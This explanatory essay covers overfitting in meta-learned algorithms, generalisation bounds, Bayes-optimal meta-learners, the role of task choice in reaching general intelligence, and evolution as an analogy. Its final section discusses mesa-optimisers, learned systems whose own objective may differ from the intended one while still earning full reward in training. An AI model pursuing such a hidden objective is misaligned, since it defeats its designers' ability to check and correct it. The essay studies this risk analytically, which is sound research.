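Hiding the details of a task from a learning rule makes some kinds of memorisation impossible. LPG and DiscoRL, for instance, can't store the right move for a position because they don't receive the position as input. But a rule can still specialise to how rewards arrive or how quickly agents learn. LPG lost its lead over A2C on Atari despite this restriction, and OPEN overfitted even though its inputs describe only the network it is training.

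Discovered algorithms that resemble established ones also tend to transfer better. People have tested Adam and PPO on an enormous range of problems and kept using them because they work, so a program that changes little in them benefits from that testing, but it also has less room to improve on them. In DiscoGen, agents that started from a working algorithm succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 75% for those that started from empty files. However, the algorithms developed from a working one often stayed close to it.

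A rule's size alone is a poor predictor of how well it works on new tasks. OPEN has only about 1,000 parameters and overfitted to a few MinAtar games. Disco103 has hundreds of thousands and did well on several unseen benchmarks, but it was discovered on a far more varied set of tasks. Goldie and colleagues tried training a second network to imitate a discovered rule, which can smooth out some of its peculiarities. Copies of LPG scored higher on average than the original on unseen games, whether they were smaller or the same size, though the results were uncertain. Copies of the version of OPEN with a memory did worse than the original.

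The evidence is strongest for using varied discovery tasks, which were associated with better transfer in the experiments with LPG, DiscoRL and DiscoGen. But even a large supply of new tasks may lack features that matter in other tasks. Gaspard discovered GREMLIN's rule on 16 games made from random neural networks. On four new games from the same generator, the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, about as much as on its discovery games. It also beat an untrained version of itself on all six games designed by people, so some of what it had learned was general, but DQN outscored it on all six.

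Gaspard's generated games give a reward at every step and always last 128 steps. In Acrobot, the agent has to build up momentum for some time before it can reach the goal. GREMLIN's agents almost never reached it within 500,000 steps, though four of the five had learned to by 4 million. The structure of the generated games could explain this slow learning, in which case training the rule on more games like them might not help it handle delayed success any faster. The rule could also have had too little training, since GREMLIN's discovery used less than 1% as much experience as Disco57's.

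## Does more compute remove overfitting or move it to the choice of tasks?

GREMLIN's search used only 16 generated games, but a larger search could use millions. There is good mathematical reason to expect that this would stop the rule from memorising the games used in the search, though much less reason to expect it to help with games the generator would never produce.

### Why a short rule can't store the answers

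Storing a route through a maze with 1,000 junctions, each with a left and a right turn, takes 1,000 bits. Storing routes through 100 such mazes takes 100,000. The instruction "keep your left hand on the wall" solves any maze without loops, and its length doesn't grow with the number of mazes. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues suggest in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019) that a search that strongly favours short programs might find a general maze-solver even if it trained on a single maze.

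This idea leads to a guarantee. Suppose each task gives the learner a score between 0 and 1 after practice, and the tasks are independent draws from one distribution. For a single rule chosen in advance, the chance that its average score on n tasks exceeds its true average by more than g is at most exp(−2ng²). A search that can produce any rule of b bits has 2ᵇ rules to choose from, and any of them might look good by luck. Adding up their chances gives at most 2ᵇ exp(−2ng²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for g gives

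gap ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for whichever rule the search picks. For δ = 0.05, some values are:

| What the search chooses | Size | Training tasks | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evolved loss function | 104 bits | 100 | 0.61 |
| An evolved loss function | 104 bits | 10,000 | 0.06 |
| A network of 200,000 parameters, 16 bits each | 3.2 million bits | About 110 million | 0.10 |

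Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a loss function from Co-Reyes and others' search could contain at most 104 bits of information. Running that loss function also takes thousands of lines of human-written code. Those lines don't count towards b if nobody chose them by looking at the training tasks.

The formula gives only an upper limit, which can be far too pessimistic. Disco103 has 754,778 parameters and used 103 games. At 16 bits per parameter, the formula allows a gap of about 200, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1 on this scale. Yet Disco103 did well on several unseen benchmarks. Liu's analysis suggests how this is possible. It measures how much information the learner's shared parameters contain about the particular tasks it trained on, rather than the length of the rule. A large network can therefore have a small gap if its parameters contain little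 information about individual tasks.

Training on many tasks can also reduce the amount of data each one needs, as Jonathan Baxter proved in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). Suppose the tasks share a set of useful features that takes W parameters to describe, and each task needs another k parameters of its own. Ignoring constants and logarithms, n tasks then need about k + W/n examples each. Examples from every task help to learn the shared features, but each task still needs enough examples to learn its own k parameters. If W is 10,000 and k is 10, a single task needs 10,010 examples, 100 tasks need 110 each, and 10,000 tasks need 11 each.

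Both results apply only to new tasks from the training distribution, such as new mazes from the same generator.

### The best learner for the wrong tasks

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out what a perfect outer loop would produce. Their learner has a memory and meets one task after another, each drawn with probability P(task). If training reduces its average loss as far as possible, it predicts as follows:

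prediction = Σ P(task | evidence so far) × (prediction if that were the task)

The learner starts by giving each task a probability equal to its frequency in training, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Nobody has to program this, because any other way of predicting would have a higher average loss. Such a learner is called Bayes-optimal for its training distribution.

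In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues checked this on 14 simple tasks with known best solutions. In ten, a recurrent network had to predict the next item in a random sequence, such as a series of coin tosses. In the other four, it chose between two slot machines. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly as ideal learners would, but their internal workings matched less closely. An ideal coin predictor only needs to count heads and tails, but the researchers suspect that their networks also remembered some of the order.

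They caution that on harder problems, training may not find the ideal solution or the network may be unable to represent it. For example, Duan and colleagues' network did worse than the Gittins index on 50 slot machines. More compute could help with both problems, but it would only bring the learner closer to the ideal for the tasks it trained on.

Suppose every coin in training lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time. The learner is then tested on a fair coin, which lands heads 11 times and tails 9 times. This evidence favours the 90% coin by 81 to 1, so the learner estimates an 89% chance of heads on the next toss. A learner trained on coins of every possible bias would estimate 55%. More tosses don't help the first learner, because the gap between the number of heads and tails tends to grow, which makes the learner more certain about which of the two training biases the coin has.

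A task that is rare in training is much less of a problem than one that is missing. For an ideal predictor, not knowing the task in advance adds at most log₂(1/P(task)) bits of loss over the whole sequence. If the task makes up one millionth of training, the limit is about 20 bits, which averages 1 bit per prediction over 20 predictions but only 0.01 bits over 2,000. If the task never occurs in training, P(task) is zero and there is no limit.

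By the same formula, expanding training from a thousand equally common tasks to a million raises the limit for each of the original tasks by only 10 bits. However, the formula applies to a learner that has found the ideal solution, and to predictions, where a mistake doesn't prevent the learner from trying again. Liu gives a less encouraging result for a learner trained on a broad, finite set of tasks and tested on a narrow part of it. If the number of training tasks grows but the number of closely related ones doesn't, the upper limit on the gap can increase.

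In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, the memoriser is the Bayes-optimal learner for the fixed list of training tasks. Perfect optimisation would produce ridge regression only if training used an endless supply of new tasks.

An outer loop can also train a learner to be careful when it lacks knowledge. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew exactly how uncertain to be, whereas people tend to avoid gambles with unknown odds. Its modified training methods produced agents sensitive to such ambiguity in simple decision experiments. Ortega and colleagues suggest adjusting how often tasks appear based on how well the learner does on them. This could help an agent trained in an imperfect simulator, which ought to explore the real world cautiously. Caution may prevent a disaster in an unfamiliar task, but it doesn't give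 the agent the skill to do it.

### Do real tasks have enough in common?

No training distribution could produce a learner that is best at everything. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that all learners do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. A number puzzle from Ortega and colleagues makes this easier to see. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 seems to continue with 5, but the formula

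t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24

gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 29. Other formulas give any other fifth number. If every continuation were equally likely, 5 would be no better a guess than 29, and no amount of compute would help.

The usual reply is that real problems share regularities, and that simple patterns are more frequent than the theorems assume. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is the most general version of this assumption. It treats a sequence as the output of an unknown computer program and gives a program of length l bits a starting weight of 2⁻ˡ. A program 20 bits shorter than another therefore gets about a million times its weight. By the formula for rare tasks, a predictor that uses these weights loses at most about l bits in total on any sequence that an l-bit program can produce.

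No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general method can tell which of them will go on producing output. But an outer loop can approximate it by training a network on the outputs of random programs, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). Their larger networks did better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence.

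Training on random programs doesn't remove the need to choose tasks. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so choosing a language makes some patterns more likely than others. This hardly matters over a very long sequence, but an agent with ten attempts at a task could do badly if the relevant pattern takes a long program to describe in that language. Many human tasks also depend on facts that no short program would generate, such as the vocabulary of French. A learner has to get these from human data or from a lot of practice.

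Language models get such facts from human text. The 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that enough varied text also forces a model to learn general methods. A network may be able to store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a method for addition would take, so memorising works better at first. But there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and the method can add any of them. The essay extends this argument to learning itself. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which the essay attributes to the enormous variety of its training data.

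The experiments with scrambled digits and regression show a similar change from memorising to learning on a small scale. They can't show how far this change goes in a language model, because nobody can list the tasks in a large part of the internet. The argument also applies only to patterns that occur often enough in the text, because a larger model or more text does little to help training find a method that hardly ever helps predict the next word.

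### What the extra compute pays for

More compute reduces overfitting when it is used to train on new tasks, if the learner is large enough to learn a general method. It can also allow longer inner loops, which let the outer loop reward learning that takes time, such as the search for the best of 21 levers. Using it to train a larger model can help or hurt, as the memorisation experiments showed.

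Using the compute to select harder on the same tasks can make overfitting worse. Suppose an outer loop tests many rules, all of which really succeed on 50% of tasks, and keeps the one with the best score. If the rules' results are independent, luck alone gives the winner roughly these average scores:

| Rules tested | Winner's score on 100 tasks | Winner's score on 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 50.8% |
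| 1,000 | 66% | 51.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 74% | 52.4% |

On new tasks, every winner would go back to 50%. In a real search, some rules are better than others, so testing more of them also finds better rules. But with only 100 tasks, a winner might score 74% by luck alone.

Training on more tasks and training longer on each task compete for the same compute. Ten billion steps of experience could cover 10,000 tasks of a million steps each, or 50 tasks of 200 million steps, the length of a full Atari run in the DiscoRL tests. The first option protects better against memorising, while the second lets the outer loop evaluate rules over a long period of learning.

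Dividing the compute budget differently cannot add anything the task generator leaves out. A million more of GREMLIN's generated games, for example, would not include one with a delayed reward. Another outer loop could search for better generators, much as PAIRED and GROOVE search for better levels within a given simulator. But that search would also need a score, and someone would have to decide which tasks the finished learner should be good at. Ortega and colleagues write that they know of no adequate formal language for working out which properties a set of tasks must have to teach a given ability.

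### Easy and hard paths to general intelligence

The exact choice of tasks may not matter much if most rich collections of tasks lead to a general learner. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (Richard Ngo, 2020) compares two hypotheses about how readily environments lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as people can. The easy paths hypothesis is that in many environments general intelligence scores much better than narrow skill, and small improvements lead towards it. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, and training usually gets stuck at narrow skills. Ngo is uncertain but thinks the hard paths hypothesis is plausible.

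He points out that researchers have repeatedly overestimated how much general intelligence a task requires. Separate systems that can do nothing else have mastered chess, Go and StarCraft. That is good evidence about games with fixed rules, but models seem to learn a much wider range of skills from predicting text. In the discussion below the essay, Ngo agreed that GPT-3 had made him think the environment mattered less than he had believed, though he doubted that a model could learn to reason from text alone. Developers have since trained models with large amounts of RL on chosen problems, so the abilities of current models don't show whether text would have been enough.

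Ngo also argues that training can only reward a model for its performance on particular tasks, so it can't directly reward success on very different ones. An outer loop partly solves this by scoring a learner on tasks that are new to it. But those tasks still come from the designers' collection, so the outer loop can't directly reward success on tasks outside that collection.

Ngo argues that we can't infer from human evolution that an environment needs no special design to produce general intelligence. Anyone who wonders about this lives on a planet where general intelligence arose, whether that happens on one inhabited planet in ten or one in a billion. He lists features of our ancestors' lives that may have been important, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods and dexterous fingers. If people became intelligent only because all of these came together, designers may find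 the right environment hard to build.

He imagines giving other animals as many neurons as people have, without needing more energy, and leaving them to evolve in their present bodies for 100 million years. He expects that most would never develop advanced mathematics or science. Nobody can run this experiment, so his prediction is mainly an intuition. The argument about inhabited planets is stronger, but it only weakens one piece of evidence that the paths are easy and provides no evidence that they are hard.

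One commenter objected that AI researchers weren't short of environments, since they still couldn't solve many of the ones they had, and that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator. Ngo asked in reply whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much compute. If not, the choice of tasks would be holding them back. On this view, the choice of tasks matters more as compute grows.

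### Evolution as a precedent

Natural selection is the best-known case of an outer loop that produced a general learner. It selected brains for survival and reproduction, and people now use those brains to learn mathematics, which no ancestor needed. In a stronger form of the comparison, learning within an AI system would add abilities much faster than training could, just as human culture added them much faster than evolution did. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* disputes that AI training would repeat this pattern.

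In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes doubts that a search like evolution will produce AGI. The analogy requires the search to do most of the design work and the resulting learner to keep acquiring knowledge after the search ends. But he thinks searches that adjust parts of an algorithm designed by people will probably be useful.

Part of his case is that people invented all the well-known learning algorithms, and that no search had produced a state-of-the-art one. That was a fair point in 2021, but Disco57 has since beaten MuZero on Atari and Procgen. The search designed a large and important part of the algorithm, although people chose the form of the DiscoRL agent's outputs and decided that it should learn by moving them towards targets.

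Byrnes also argues that automated design suits programs that are complicated but quick to test, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and can take weeks to run. If every test of a general learner took months, the outer loop would receive only dozens of bits of information in a reasonable time. For example, if each test took a month and gave one bit, by showing only whether a change was an improvement, collecting 104 bits would take almost nine years. Testing 1,000 versions at once and choosing the best could provide up to 10 bits a month, but would take 1,000 times as much compute. DiscoRL avoids much of the wait by calculating gradients after short stretches of learning.

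Under the bound, a slow outer loop that receives only 104 bits from its tasks can't store many answers to them, which limits overfitting. For the same reason, it can't move far from the algorithm people gave it. A search that designs a learner from scratch needs much more information from its tasks, and therefore many more tasks to prevent overfitting.

Another of Byrnes's objections is a version of the memorisation problem. Suppose an outer loop trains a system to read a biology textbook and answer questions about it. The system can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing biology, and the more it knows at the start, the less training will improve its ability to learn. This problem didn't arise in evolution, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, too little to store what an adult knows. Designers could limit a system's starting knowledge in the same way, but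 the system would then lack the knowledge that makes language models useful.

He adds that it would be simpler to leave the original training algorithm running while people use the system. If that algorithm can already build up knowledge, the search would have to invent a second way of doing the same thing. The second way might also be slow. A neural network that learned to sort would use matrix multiplications, which is far slower than sorting with ordinary code. The objection about speed is weaker for searches in which a language model writes code, because that code can use the computer's sorting functions directly.

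A search like evolution is still possible. It succeeded at least once, in producing humans, but we can infer little from that about how likely another search is to succeed or how much compute it would need. Evolution also didn't fully avoid overfitting to the environment. People can learn almost anything, but they still crave sugar and fat, a craving that helped their ancestors when food was scarce and harms many people now.

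### When a learned system searches for itself

Hubinger and colleagues explain why varied tasks might produce a mesa-optimiser, a trained program that itself searches for actions that score well on some objective. A chess program searches in this way if it examines possible moves rather than playing stored replies.

They illustrate the argument with a simple model. Training has a total of P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. The environment has N kinds of task, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a program that does x bits of its own optimising in whatever task it meets. It has to divide the rest among all the tasks, so each task receives

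(P − f(x)) / N + x

To see what this implies, suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x². The best choices of x are:

| Kinds of task (N) | Best x | Bits per task with search | Bits per task without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

If there are only ten kinds of task, training can just as well produce a separate answer for each, but if there are a thousand, it works best when devoted entirely to producing a program that can find answers itself.

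The assumption that every task needs a different policy favours search. If the tasks share useful habits, a network can learn them once and use them on every task. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. They also point out that gradient descent improves a network in small steps. If a partial search algorithm is no better than none, training may never reach a complete one.

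*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* challenges another part of the argument. A search procedure may be shorter to describe than a long list of habits, but it takes more computation to run. Gradient descent usually trains networks that do a fixed amount of computation for each output, and it does little to favour short descriptions. A network might therefore perform better by using its limited steps on a large collection of habits. The essay allows for exceptions such as random mazes, which have few regularities to exploit. Hubinger and colleagues similarly expect a penalty on running time to make learned search less likely.

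The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. One commenter on the essay expects networks to learn both habits that narrow the options and a short search among those that remain. Language models can also spend more steps on a harder problem by writing out their reasoning before they answer. This weakens the objection based on a fixed amount of computation, though it doesn't show how much of that reasoning is search.

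Learned search would reduce one kind of overfitting, because a system that can work out an answer doesn't need to have stored it. But the system's objective also comes from training and may differ from the one its designers intended. As with reward-seeking, a system with the wrong objective can still get full reward in training, and more powerful search would only make it better at pursuing that objective.
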